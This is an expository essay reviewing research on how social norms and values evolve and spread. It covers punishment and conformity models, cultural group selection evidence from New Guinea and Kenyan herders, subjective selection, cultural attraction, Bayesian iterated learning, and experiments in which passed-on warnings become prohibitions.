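People give up much less by punishing those who break a norm than by following it, because they punish only when somebody breaks it. Suppose 20 households maintain an irrigation ditch (the numbers are invented). Each household gives up 10 units a year to do the work. Every household means to help but fails to turn up one year in a hundred. Each punisher gives up 1 unit to punish a shirker, and the shirker loses 2 units per punisher. A household that shirks when everyone punishes therefore loses about 40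 units, so working is the better choice. A household that works on the ditch but leaves the punishing to others saves 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2 units a year, and if people copy it, punishment dies out and the ditch silts up. But a weight on conformity of only 0.005 outweighs this saving.

| What a household does | Cost per year compared with not doing it | Weight on conformity needed to keep it common |
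|---|---|---|
| Works on the ditch, when nobody punishes | about 10 | more than 0.5 |
| Punishes shirkers | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Punishes those who don't punish shirkers | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Punishes those who don't punish the non-punishers | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

Each further kind of punishment is needed less often and so is less of a burden on those who carry it out, which means that even a very slight tendency to conform will keep most people willing to carry out one of them. If households punish neighbours who let shirkers off, it is in each household's interest to punish shirkers, and if most households punish shirkers, it is in each household's interest to work on the ditch.

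The lower rows of the table are hard to picture in a real village. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a paper critical of this approach, questions whether people punish neighbours who cooperate but don't punish others. The village in the example doesn't need such punishment, since a weight of 0.005 on conformity already protects ordinary punishment. Henrich and Boyd also show that conformity can make up the difference when penalties alone are too small to make cooperation worthwhile. They suggest this might explain why Americans pay more tax than fear of the authorities would justify.

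None of this guarantees a useful norm, since the same conformity and punishment could keep a village from digging a ditch at all. Different groups may therefore settle into different stable norms, and competition between the groups then determines which norms become common. The decline in the two villages no longer happens, because people within each group now do better by following its norm.

*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* says one group's norms can replace another's if the group grows faster, its neighbours copy it, or it defeats them in direct conflict. Conflict needn't kill anyone, because the losers may disband and join the winners, as *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds a well-known simulation, points out. Copying is probably the fastest of the three. In the model of *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, people sometimes imitate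 successful members of neighbouring groups, and good norms that arose in different places can end up together in the same group. But copying works only for what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of radio antennas, which rival crews can spot from a distance. Rivals can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it would spread only if crews without it went out of business. Outsiders can't see values either, so values should spread more like bookkeeping.

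### Why people would internalize a norm at all

A household could do everything in the ditch example just to avoid the fines. Someone who works only for that reason can skip work whenever nobody is watching, so it seems natural selection should favour her over a neighbour who has internalized the norm.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1990 that people who readily accept what others teach them, a trait he called docility, gain a great deal, because nobody could find out alone which plants are safe or how to get on with in-laws. But some of the teaching helps the group and harms the learner, and with limited time and knowledge she can't tell which parts do. If she gains 5 units of benefit from being teachable and loses 2 by following the altruistic instructions, she is still 3 ahead of someone who refuses to be taught. A society can therefore teach its members to make sacrifices, as long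 as they lose less by making them than they gain from the rest of the teaching.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, Gintis (2003) turned Simon's argument into a genetic model. One gene gives people the capacity to internalize norms. Gintis describes this capacity as having a goal that society can program. The capacity reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction *u*, but internalizing a useful norm, such as planning ahead or keeping clean, raises it by a fraction *t*. With *u* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.3, someone who has internalized the norm has about 1.24 surviving children (0.95 × 1.3) for every one that someone without the gene has.

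Gintis argues that a person without the gene could act on a useful norm whenever it would benefit him, but doesn't want to. Animals pursue the things they evolved to want, and do not calculate their number of descendants. When culture changed human life within a few thousand years, evolved wants no longer matched what was good for survival, and genes changed too slowly to correct them. A farmer who wants only what his ancestors wanted may eat his seed corn in a hungry winter, while a neighbour who has come to think this shameful still has some to plant in spring.

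Gintis then adds an altruistic norm that costs its holder a fraction *s* of her children. A child with the gene can pick it up from her parents. If she doesn't, other people may still teach it to her, with a probability of γ times the share of the population that holds it. The altruistic norm can persist if *s* is smaller than γ. If people also switch to more successful ways of life with a strength *k*, it persists only if

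k < (γ − s)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05, the norm survives unless *k* is above 0.36. If the sacrifice rises to *s* = 0.2, the limit drops to 0.14. Gintis uses this to explain why no society has lasted long by asking people to contribute what they can and take only what they need. Honesty is easier to internalize, since telling the truth is usually in a person's own interest.

So far, nothing in the model makes costly norms good for the group, and people could internalize pointless ones just as easily. Gintis therefore simulated 256 groups of 100 people and gave each group its own norm, which could help or harm its members. Successful groups grew, 5% of people typically moved to a neighbouring group in each round, and copies of other groups replaced those that died out. Within 100 rounds, the share of people following such a norm rose from about 10% to more than 85%, and no group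 with a harmful norm survived. Groups whose members were quick to copy successful individuals did worse, although copying helped the individuals who did it.

The model is better at explaining how the capacity to internalize norms could last than how it began. A child with one internalizing parent has a one in four chance of receiving both the gene and the norm, so while the gene is rare, its holders would need to leave more than twice as many children as other people for it to spread. Gintis lists ways the gene could overcome this, such as people marrying partners like themselves. But the simulation starts with 26 people in every group of 100 already able to internalize norms.

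The argument also depends on people being unable to tell a norm that benefits them from one that harms them. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, find this hard to believe for sacrifices as obvious as going to war. Gintis replies that a norm's effects aren't obvious. People have commonly believed that immorality causes disease, as poor hygiene really does, and they can test only a few of the beliefs they grow up with. This is a good answer for small sacrifices, but it is less convincing for war, because people see their relatives die in it.

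### Groups facing nature and groups facing each other

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, don't assume that internalizing brings any separate benefit. Their simulated people start out caring only about material payoffs. They decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish free riders, and the capacity to internalize can evolve from almost nothing. In a later version of the model, which *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* describes, each person chooses the actions that give the highest

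U = (1 − η)π + η(v_x·x + v_y·y)

where π is her material payoff, x is 1 if she contributes and 0 if not, and y is the same for punishing. The society sets v_x and v_y, the moral value of each action, and η is the inherited strength of internalization. Suppose contributing costs her 1 more than it brings her, and her society gives it a moral value of 2. She contributes if 2η is more than 1 − η, which means that η must be above one-third. At η = 1 she would contribute whatever it cost.

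The 2017 models cover two situations. In "us-vs.-nature" games, what a group gets depends on its own members' efforts, as when people hunt large animals together. In "us-vs.-them" games, it depends on their efforts compared with those of other groups, as in a fight over land. Internalization evolved in both, which means that a capacity for values doesn't require a history of war.

Internalization evolved much more easily, and had much larger effects, when the norm was to punish free riders. A norm of only contributing had little effect. Most people came to internalize norms moderately, but some populations also contained a few "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" people, whom norms didn't affect at all. Participants in the traffic-light experiment varied in a similar way. Some waited whatever others did, and some didn't wait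 at all.

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* repeated the simulation in groups of 16 people, using 121 combinations of the values a norm places on contributing and punishing. When the norm placed a much higher value on punishing than on contributing, more than 80% of people contributed. When it placed the highest possible value on contributing and half that value on punishing, only about 3% did. This is probably because people who have internalized a duty to contribute are at a disadvantage to free riders, who share the benefit without contributing, so selection removes the capacity to internalize norms and cooperation declines as a result. People who have internalized a duty to punish make free riding less advantageous for everybody else.

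The same paper also modeled a preference for following the majority. This preference hardly evolved when people started without it. But if they already had it, because following the majority had been useful for other purposes, it could replace punishment in supporting cooperation. So the models allow two kinds of cooperative society, one relying mainly on punishment and the other on conformity.

These models assume that the norm already exists and that following it benefits the group. They show why people might have evolved to hold values, but not why they hold particular ones. In a press release from the institute NIMBioS, Gavrilets suggested that the models can help explain why institutions borrowed from other countries so often fail. A law may well fail where nobody has internalized the norm behind it, but the models don't explain how people would come to internalize it.

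In Odouard and colleagues' model, the norm depends on behaviour, because internalizers follow whatever most of their group does, even when this leaves them worse off. Half of all actions go unseen and so can't be punished. The researchers expected internalizers to become common in successful groups, but on average internalizers never made up more than about a third of the population. They still raised cooperation substantially, mainly by changing what others did. The effect was largest when only about 10% of people were internalizers. Internalizers pushed groups towards full cooperation or none, set off cooperation where it had been very rare, and made it last longer. If real populations are like this, a value could shape a whole society even if only a minority internalizes it.

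Cooperation of this kind needn't be fair. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, people first produce something together and then fight in pairs over the shares. Groups whose members began as equals came to cooperate and also to have a firm ranking. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) adds an authority, such as a church or a government, that promotes its own values. In the long run, the average behaviour and attitudes in the model settle between what benefits individuals and what the authority wants. The authority's teaching, like the lord's punishment of his serfs, could therefore spread values that don't benefit the group.

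### Evidence from New Guinea and Kenya

Competition between groups can have much effect on norms only if groups disappear often enough. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) looked for evidence in ethnographers' reports on New Guinea, where small groups fought each other regularly before colonial governments stopped them. Groups broke up quite often, usually because they lost a war, and most of the survivors took refuge elsewhere. Soltis and colleagues estimated from the rate of these breakups that a single useful practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region. This is fast compared with genetic evolution, but far too slow to explain a change in values within a lifetime. The estimate leaves out copying between groups, which could spread practices much faster.

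Groups must also differ from each other in their norms. Researchers measure this with a number called cultural F_ST, the share of all the variation in a norm that lies between groups and not within them. For two groups of equal size it is

F_ST = [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)²] / [2p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who hold the norm in each group and p̄ is the average. In the two villages, with 80% and 20%, it comes to (0.09 + 0.09)/(2 × 0.25) = 0.36. If the figures were 60% and 40%, it would be only 0.04.

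Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied four herding peoples in the same dry part of northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These groups compete for grass and water and raid each other's cattle, and in one Turkana area raids cause about half of all deaths among adult men. The researchers asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 norms about subjects such as theft, raiding and family life, then calculated F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups. It was between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups, and at most 0.058 for clans and territorial sections within a group. By comparison, the largest genetic F_ST in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in Congo was 0.002. Migrants bring their genes with them but tend to adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally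 different for much longer than they stay genetically different.

Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing his animals. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. People approved of cooperation much less when the two groups' norms differed more. If F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding were the best predictor of approval, as one would expect if war had selected the norms. Handley and Mathew say, though, that they couldn't have predicted this result.

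The result is weaker than it sounds because the analysis couldn't show that people favour culturally closer ethnic groups over more distant ones. Everyone who read about a stranger from an unnamed "different ethnic group" was assigned the same F_ST value, the average for all six pairs of groups. Much of the effect must come from people being more willing to help their own ethnic group than outsiders, which nearly every theory of cooperation predicts. Handley and Mathew named a particular outside group only when they asked the Rendille about the Samburu, and the prediction failed in that case. The Rendille approved of helping Samburu strangers more often than strangers from another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and depend on good relations with a stronger neighbour, and that their elders may have agreed on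 the norm deliberately. Geography is also hard to rule out as an explanation for the overall result, because cultural and physical distance were correlated at 0.93.

Handley and Mathew regard an earlier study of business firms as the most direct support so far. It found that workers cooperated more when competition between firms increased. This shows that competition affects behaviour, but workers may cooperate because they fear losing their jobs, without changing what they value.

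### Whether individual and family benefits are enough

Many evolutionary biologists think that this account makes human cooperation look more mysterious than it is. Their starting point is Hamilton's rule, which says that a helpful trait spreads if

rB − C > 0

C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to others, and r measures how much more likely the helper's partners are to share the trait than they would be by chance. Close relatives share many genes, so people make great sacrifices for their children but rarely for strangers.

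In simple cases, this rule and selection at two levels are two ways of doing the same calculation. In the two villages, on average 68% of a sharer's neighbours are sharers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of a non-sharer's. The difference, 0.36, is r, and it equals F_ST. In a critical review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) concludes that the two approaches differ mainly in perspective, though mathematicians still argue about more complicated cases. The main disagreement is about whether anything maintains cultural differences between groups, and whether people act against their own interests.

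Smith finds little support for the idea that conformity does the first of these. In economic games, people who could see what others did mostly copied the highest earners, and cooperation fell because the highest earners were the most selfish. People also adjust how much they cooperate without copying anyone, for example when they know they will meet a partner again. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that modest punishment by individuals can produce a lot of cooperation by itself, and that theorists therefore turned to competition between groups too soon. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests another possibility, partner choice: people who depended on shared food would have preferred partners who found sharing rewarding in itself, since such partners are more reliable. People who had internalized the norm would then have gained from it personally, even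 without competition between groups. This would only work if others could tell who was sincere, which is difficult unless people show their sincerity by making sacrifices.

Competition between groups also has its own difficulty. If a village that shares food takes the land of another that shares food, the value does not spread. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes a cancellation effect between groups that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible.

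The sharpest dispute has been over strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward people who follow norms and punish those who break them, even with no expectation of gain. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (Vromen, 2017) describes the main evidence, an experiment by Fehr and Gächter. Participants could put money into a common fund, or keep it and still share in the fund. Contributions in such games usually shrink from round to round. But when participants could pay to punish those who kept their money, 84% did so at least once, and contributions rose. Bowles, Gintis and others concluded that people have a taste for fairness and that cultural group selection helped create it.

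The biologist Stuart West and colleagues objected that this confuses two kinds of explanation. Anger at cheats may explain why someone punishes them (a proximate explanation), but not why people evolved to get angry at cheats (an ultimate explanation). Vromen replies that the supporters of strong reciprocity don't make this mistake, because they treat the anger as needing an evolutionary explanation and build models to provide one. That seems right, but their explanation could still be wrong. The anger might have evolved in small groups where people benefited from a reputation for punishing cheats, and participants may still have felt it in a laboratory where that reputation brought no benefit.

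Part of the disagreement is over what counts as altruism. West and colleagues call an act altruistic only if it reduces a person's lifetime number of offspring, while others also count any short-term sacrifice. Boyd has moved away from claims about altruism. Smith quotes him as saying that the theory predicts norms that benefit the group and are maintained by self-interest. In that version, nobody needs to make a real sacrifice, and people keep to the norms mainly because they would be punished for breaking them.

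Handley and Mathew answer the critics by pointing to the cattle raids. Every herder knows the harm raiding does, and elders regularly try to negotiate peace. If people adopted norms because they benefited from them, they should long ago have agreed to stop raiding their neighbours. Instead, Turkana norms forbid raids on nearly a million other Turkana, most of them strangers, and encourage raids on everyone else. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because distance had no clear effect of its own on whom people thought they should help. The argument is reasonable, but the benefits of peace aren't enough to make it possible, since a people that stops raiding first may lose its cattle. Young men may also gain cattle from raids that harm everyone else.

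Smith accepts that larger and better organised groups have often displaced others, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers, but thinks the models understate how much people judge and reshape norms in their own interest. A norm can also spread without people following it. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably took from richer, higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters, which suits a poor people whose sons struggle to find wives.

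## The view that people keep the values they find appealing

A successful village's norms can spread only if people elsewhere are willing to adopt them. A herder who hears that the next valley fasts before a raid will wonder whether fasting would help, whether her friends would laugh, and whether she could stand it. Some researchers think that this selection by individuals explains more of culture than competition between groups does. In one version of this view, people keep what seems to serve their goals. In the other, they change what they hear, mostly without meaning to, until it fits how they already think.

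Both versions explain well why similar norms and beliefs turn up all over the world, but they are less convincing about values. The first mostly takes people's goals for granted, and the second needs an explanation of where people's mental leanings come from.

### Keeping what seems to work

In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh (2022) argues that people judge practices and beliefs by how well they seem to satisfy their goals, then keep and pass on the ones that seem best. He calls this subjective selection. Over generations, it makes culture "effective-seeming", and also effective where people can judge results well. A hunter can tell which of two spears is better at killing deer, so spears improve. It is much harder to tell whether a ritual cures fever, since most fevers pass anyway, so a healing ritual only has to look powerful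 for people to keep it.

The process also slows the spread of useful habits whose benefits are hard to see. Boiling water prevents disease, but people who boil it still fall ill sometimes, and people who don't may stay well for months. The habit has often failed to spread. If people copied the healthiest families, boiling water should have spread even where nobody understood why it worked.

Shamans, who enter a trance or another altered state to deal with spirits, are a standard example. One survey found them in more than 90% of 47 societies. A father with a sick child wants to do something, so he goes to the healer who seems best able to reach the spirits. Trances, frightening initiations and long fasts make a healer seem unlike ordinary people. In field experiments on the Indonesian island of Siberut, Mentawai participants took a shaman's self-denial as a sign of supernatural powers.

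We could explain any custom this way by inventing a goal for it afterwards, so researchers need to name the goal in advance. They could then lower people's confidence that a ritual works, without changing what it does, and see whether people give it up. If the view is right, people should also drop the ritual when something else seems to serve the goal better, and those who don't have the goal should rarely perform it.

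### Piety, fairness and purity

People often lose by being honest but usually gain when others are. They therefore have a reason to praise honesty and to repeat stories about gods who punish thieves. Repeating a story takes little effort, and everyone hopes it will restrain the others. This explanation of piety requires only that people think the stories restrain others, whether or not they do. People who trust others less, and people who want more control over what others do, are more likely to endorse punishing gods. On Siberut, people believe that a water spirit punishes those who don't share food, and sharing food is one of the few duties there that ordinary justice doesn't enforce.

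Subjective selection explains some norms of fairness by what each side wants after a wrong. Victims want payment and offenders want to avoid a feud, so both can accept a rule that the payment should match the injury. In northern Somalia, blood money satisfied the victim's relatives but did little to deter killing. Groups of up to several thousand people split the payment, and the anthropologist I. M. Lewis noted that each member's part could be tiny. If the main purpose were to deter wrongdoing, the killer would have to pay enough for it to be a burden.

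Purity rules are harder to explain, because nobody seems to gain when a neighbour stops dancing. Many societies have condemned gluttony, drink, masturbation, immodest dress and music. In their moral disciplining account, Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard argue that people condemn harmless pleasures because they expect them to weaken self-control, which everyone needs in order to cooperate. Keeping a promise, for example, often means giving up something now for the sake of a relationship that brings benefits later. If a man can't resist overeating, his neighbours may doubt that he can resist stealing. Regular prayer and fasting seem to train the same self-control, which would explain why piety and temperance often go together. The three researchers reject the common explanation that people condemn these pleasures out of a disgust unrelated to cooperation.

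This account covers more cases than Scott Alexander's suggestion that purity began as a summary of the risk of disease, since it also explains rules against overeating, which doesn't spread disease. It also implies that people will object less to each other's pleasures when they worry less about being cheated, and Fitouchi, André and Baumard use this to explain the decline of puritanism in rich Western societies. The account is less able to explain taboos that demand no restraint, such as a ban on a meat that nobody wants to eat. A defender could say that keeping any strict rule is good practice in self-control, but then almost every taboo would count as support. People may also be wrong that indulgence leads to cheating, in which case giving up pleasures such as dancing would not make them cheat less.

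These explanations are all about what people want from each other. They explain why someone would preach temperance, but not why she would stay sober alone in a hotel. In subjective selection, people judge a practice by goals they already have. The most basic goals, such as food, sex, status and safety, come from evolution. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh's theory, objects that people also learn goals from each other, and that these goals change and build up over time.

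The objection is especially serious for values, because a value is itself a goal. For example, a monk may want to be humble for its own sake. Subjective selection can explain why his monastery uses silence to teach humility, but explaining why he wants to be humble requires another account, such as conditioned reinforcement or adopting the values of people he loves.

### Ideas rebuilt at each step

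The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people copy ideas badly. Someone who retells a story remembers the gist and makes up the rest, and so does the next person. A tradition should therefore become unrecognisable within a few generations unless something keeps it stable. Sperber argues that traditions last because people's minds rebuild ideas in similar ways. If a boy hears *Little Red Riding Hood* without its happy ending, he is likely to add one when he retells it. The happy ending is a cultural attractor, a form that ideas tend to return to, and the process is called cultural attraction.

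Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, describe a cycle in which people form ideas from what others say and do, then influence others through their own words and actions. Each person may change an idea only slightly, but changes in the same direction add up. This is how tunes become singable and moral systems become acceptable to the people who live by them. Physical surroundings also shape behavior. For example, chairs in Japan are lower than European ones, so people there sit lower without having learned to do so from others.

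An idea can become common through attraction even if nobody prefers it. Suppose elders teach 100 children not to eat with strangers during an epidemic. Years later, 30 of them teach the rule as they heard it, and 70 teach that strangers' food is unclean. The 70 found a claim about the food easier to remember than a condition about epidemics, and none of them compared the two versions and chose the second. Fairness could spread in the same way. A fisherman who has forgotten how his grandfather's crew divided the catch will probably guess that they took equal shares, not that two-sevenths went to the man with the oldest boat.

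Examples like these are easy to invent, so they are much stronger support if we can also say when such leanings prevail. A theorem about chains of learners gives a precise answer for one kind of learner.

### A chain that ends at its learners' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each person learns a language from what the previous person said. The mathematics also applies to other things people learn, including social norms. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible rule a probability before she has seen any evidence. She then sees some evidence d from her teacher and works out the new probability of each rule h with Bayes' rule:

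P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the chance that a teacher with rule h would produce this evidence, and P(d) is the chance of the evidence averaged over all the rules. The learner then samples, picking a rule at random according to the new probabilities, so she adopts a rule with a probability of 90% nine times out of ten. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given rule in the chain moves towards its prior probability, whatever the first person believed.

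Suppose that people divide food either equally (rule A) or by rank (rule B). Every learner has a prior of 70% for A and sees her teacher serve one meal. Teachers follow their own rule 80% of the time and the other rule 20% of the time. After seeing equal shares, a learner gives A a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903

After seeing shares by rank, she gives it

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.368

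If the first teacher holds B, he serves equal shares 20% of the time. The chance that his pupil adopts A is therefore 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. If he holds A, the same calculation gives 0.796.

| Learners since the first teacher | Chance of A if the first teacher held B | Chance of A if the first teacher held A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 71.0% |
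| 4 | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| many | 70% | 70% |

At 70%, the changes in the two directions cancel out. A changes to B in 0.7 × 0.204 = 14.3% of lessons, and B changes to A in 0.3 × 0.475 = 14.3%. The first teacher's rule matters less with every step, and every new learner starts with the same prior. The result doesn't depend on a limit on how much a teacher can pass on, and better evidence only delays it. If teachers followed their own rule 95% of the time, a chain that started with B would have a 15% chance of being at A after one step and a 64% chance after ten, but the chance would still settle at 70%.

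Chains of real people have behaved similarly in an experiment on a less emotional subject. Each participant used the previous participant's guesses to learn how one quantity depends on another. Most chains ended with a straight rising line, whatever relationship they had started with.

The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way and know how often teachers depart from their own rule. It also assumes that each learner has one teacher, or learns from a random member of a large population. In later models, where learners heard from several people or where the things people talked about influenced the language, the outcome no longer depended on the prior alone. The theorem also requires some chance of switching between rules, because if teachers never departed from their own rule and no meal fitted both rules, a chain that started with B would keep it forever.

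Even where the theorem applies, the prior needn't be innate. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before she adopts a rule. That depends partly on her limited memory and on whatever she has learned elsewhere. Children might lean towards equal shares because they have spent years watching adults cut cakes into equal slices. The theorem would then explain one part of their culture by another, which would itself still need explaining.

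The result also changes if learners always adopt the likeliest rule instead of sampling. In the example, a learner who sees equal shares then adopts A, and one who sees shares by rank adopts B. Under either rule, 20% of lessons lead the learner to adopt the other one, so in the long run half of learners hold A. The prior for A makes no difference if it is between 50% and 80%. Above 80%, one meal is never enough evidence for B, so every learner adopts A.

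But suppose half the meals fit both rules, because everyone present has the same rank. Learners who see such a meal learn nothing from it and adopt A, the rule they already lean towards. A then settles at 86%, even if its prior is only 51%. A slight leaning that everybody shares can therefore produce a strong custom, so it is risky to infer from a widespread value that people have a strong natural taste for it.

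Selective copying can also move a population away from the prior. Griffiths and Kalish give an equation for large populations in which some people attract more learners than others, but they solve it only for the case where everyone attracts the same number. They warn that selection could change their results. We can put the two food rules into their equation and assume that dividing by rank brings success, making learners twice as likely to pick any given holder of B as any given holder of A.

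| How often teachers follow their own rule | Share holding A if learners pick teachers at random | Share holding A if holders of B attract twice as many learners |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 62% |
| 95% | 70% | 28% |

Success hardly matters with the less reliable teachers, because 47.5% of learners would adopt A even if all of them learned from a holder of B. With the more reliable teachers, the successful rule becomes the more common one even though most learners are inclined against it. So whether appeal or success decides which values last depends a lot on how faithfully people pass values on, and nobody has measured this well.

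### Where appeal and group competition disagree

This view and the account based on competition between groups differ partly in emphasis. Both fit the case of a villager who copies a richer village's irrigation because she thinks it will help her. They conflict when a norm's appeal to people doesn't match its effects on their group.

Competition between groups cannot remove a harmful belief that every group holds. Suppose a belief in witches makes villages suspicious and weak. Competition should favour villages without the belief, but there will be none if nearly everyone finds witches a convincing explanation for a sudden death. A village that somehow lost the belief might soon regain it. People can also change their minds in an afternoon, whereas competition through the defeat of groups is slow, as the estimate from New Guinea suggests.

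The accounts also differ about why belief in punishing gods spread. If it spread because it helped groups, it should make people more cooperative, but researchers dispute whether it does. If it spread because people want to control each other, it should fade when they come to trust each other, even if no group has defeated or imitated another. The link between belief and distrust fits the second explanation, but we would also expect it if distrustful groups had the most to gain from such gods.

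Explanations based on appeal have trouble accounting for norms that hardly anyone likes. In Henrich and Boyd's model, punishment can preserve a norm that every household would rather be without. Supporters of subjective selection could reply that such norms usually appeal to somebody powerful, as a serf's obedience appealed to his lord. This is often true, but then the spread of a value depends on who has power as well as on what people find appealing.

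Appeal also explains the similarities between cultures better than their differences. The Turkana and the Samburu presumably have similar minds, and they live in the same dry region, yet they disagree about many norms. Nettle and Heintz allow that where people's psychology only weakly favors particular norms, many traditions can be equally stable, and history or local conditions determine which one a people has. Competition between groups can then act on the differences in those norms.

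### Explanations that use both

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats selection between ideas and changes to ideas in people's minds as two dynamics of cultural evolution. An observer can find them hard to tell apart. If purity rules become more common over a century, the people who hold them may have attracted more followers, or people may have misremembered other rules as purity rules. To find out which happened, a historian would need to know who learned the rules from whom and how the wording changed as they were passed on.

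*Cultural selection* (Lewens, 2024) compares cultural change with biological evolution. Natural selection sorts variants, but the way bodies develop makes some much more likely to arise than others. In culture, people's minds could similarly determine which variants arise, and selection could then sort them.

The main example is manioc, a root that is poisonous unless people prepare it carefully. The Tukanoan people of the Amazon wait two days before cooking their manioc bread. Manioc is often used to show that people can copy a life-saving procedure without understanding it. Lewens replies that blind copying can't explain how anyone came up with the procedure, and attributes it partly to deliberate learning and a general taste for fermented food. People who waited because they liked the flavour could have made their bread safer by accident.

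A norm of loyalty in American prisons seems to have spread through a similar combination. Until the late 1950s, prisoners mostly spent time with people they had known outside. In 1957, young Mexican American inmates in California formed a gang to protect themselves. Members joined for life and had to give up their loyalty to any street gang. The gang came to dominate the prison, and other inmates set up gangs with similar rules to compete. The founders adopted the norm because it seemed useful, and competition between groups made it common. It is harder to tell whether members came to value loyalty for its own sake, since leaving could be dangerous.

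Lewens points out that Charles Darwin also used selection to explain only part of morality. Darwin thought that natural selection first gave people instincts to care for their children, and that competition between tribes then widened their concern to the whole tribe. The later steps depend on language, experience and reasoning, which people use to learn what helps others and to make rules about it. Once people care about fellow citizens they have never met, Darwin argued, only an artificial barrier keeps them from caring about people of all nations. If so, concern for everyone should be an attractor for people who reason about whom to care for. But the Turkana spare strangers among their own people and still raid neighbouring peoples, so the barrier may be harder to cross than Darwin thought.

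## Whether passing on advice turns it into a value

According to the compression view, the stallholder's granddaughter, who hears "Don't cheat people" without the reasons, will come to feel that cheating is bad in itself. Researchers can test part of this by having people pass advice along a chain and checking what the last people in the chain believe. So far, they have found that a warning can turn into a prohibition within four steps. They have not found that anyone comes to care about the prohibition, which is what would make it a value.

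### From a warning to a prohibition

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, trace the change to two weak tendencies. One is biased pedagogy, the tendency of teachers to say what is useful in few words. Someone who knows about a poisonous berry can say "The berries are poisonous", "Don't eat the berries", or both. Saying both helps a learner most, but "Don't eat the berries" is shorter and still tells the learner what to do. In a large collection of speech to young children that Partington and colleagues cite, parents tended to give flat commands such as "Don't hit anybody with that".

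The other tendency, deontic inference, is found in learners. Deontic judgements are about what is forbidden, required or permitted. "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice and "Don't hit your brother" is a rule, but a child who hears "Don't dax" can't tell which it is. If she tends to hear a rule, she will conclude that daxing is forbidden.

Small tendencies like these can add up over a chain of teachers, because a teacher who never heard the reason can't pass it on. Suppose one in five teachers who know the reason leaves it out. After four teachers, 41% of learners still hear it (0.8⁴), and after ten, 11% do.

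In the main study, participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks. One text said that it was unsafe for Glerks to eat purple berries because the berries were poisonous to them. The other four were about rivers that freeze the blood, trees with weak branches, bushes with snakes and caves with tigers. None of the five texts mentioned a rule. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. They then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each person in the next generation read a randomly chosen message from the previous one instead of the original text, and did the same tasks. These chains of messages ran for four generations, with about 90 people per generation for each text.

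Over the generations, fewer messages gave reasons and more gave only a command. The average rating for "forbidden" was 3.48 among people who had read the original text and written nothing, and it rose to 4.32 in the fourth generation. The rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82, and the ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" fell. Participants still believed the action was unsafe, though fewer of them had read why.

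The effect is reliable but not large. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so people who read the original text were undecided about whether the action was forbidden, and the fourth generation only leaned towards thinking it was. People seem to read some "ought" into plain facts even before anyone gives them an instruction. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* gives the example of Martin, whose recipe will taste better with olive oil, and people readily conclude that he *should* use it. The chains therefore strengthened a reading already available to the first participants.

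### Other starting points

Four further studies, which brought the total to 3,688 participants, each changed one part of the design.

| Study | What the first generation read | Change in the "forbidden" rating per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an action is unsafe for Glerks | +0.24 |
| 2 | Glerks think purple berries are "icky" | +0.64 |
| 3 | purple berries are poisonous to Hibbles (the writer is a Glerk) | +0.63 |
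| 4 | Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries | −0.21 |
| 5 | an action is unsafe for Glerks (the message is for a newcomer, not a child) | +0.26 |

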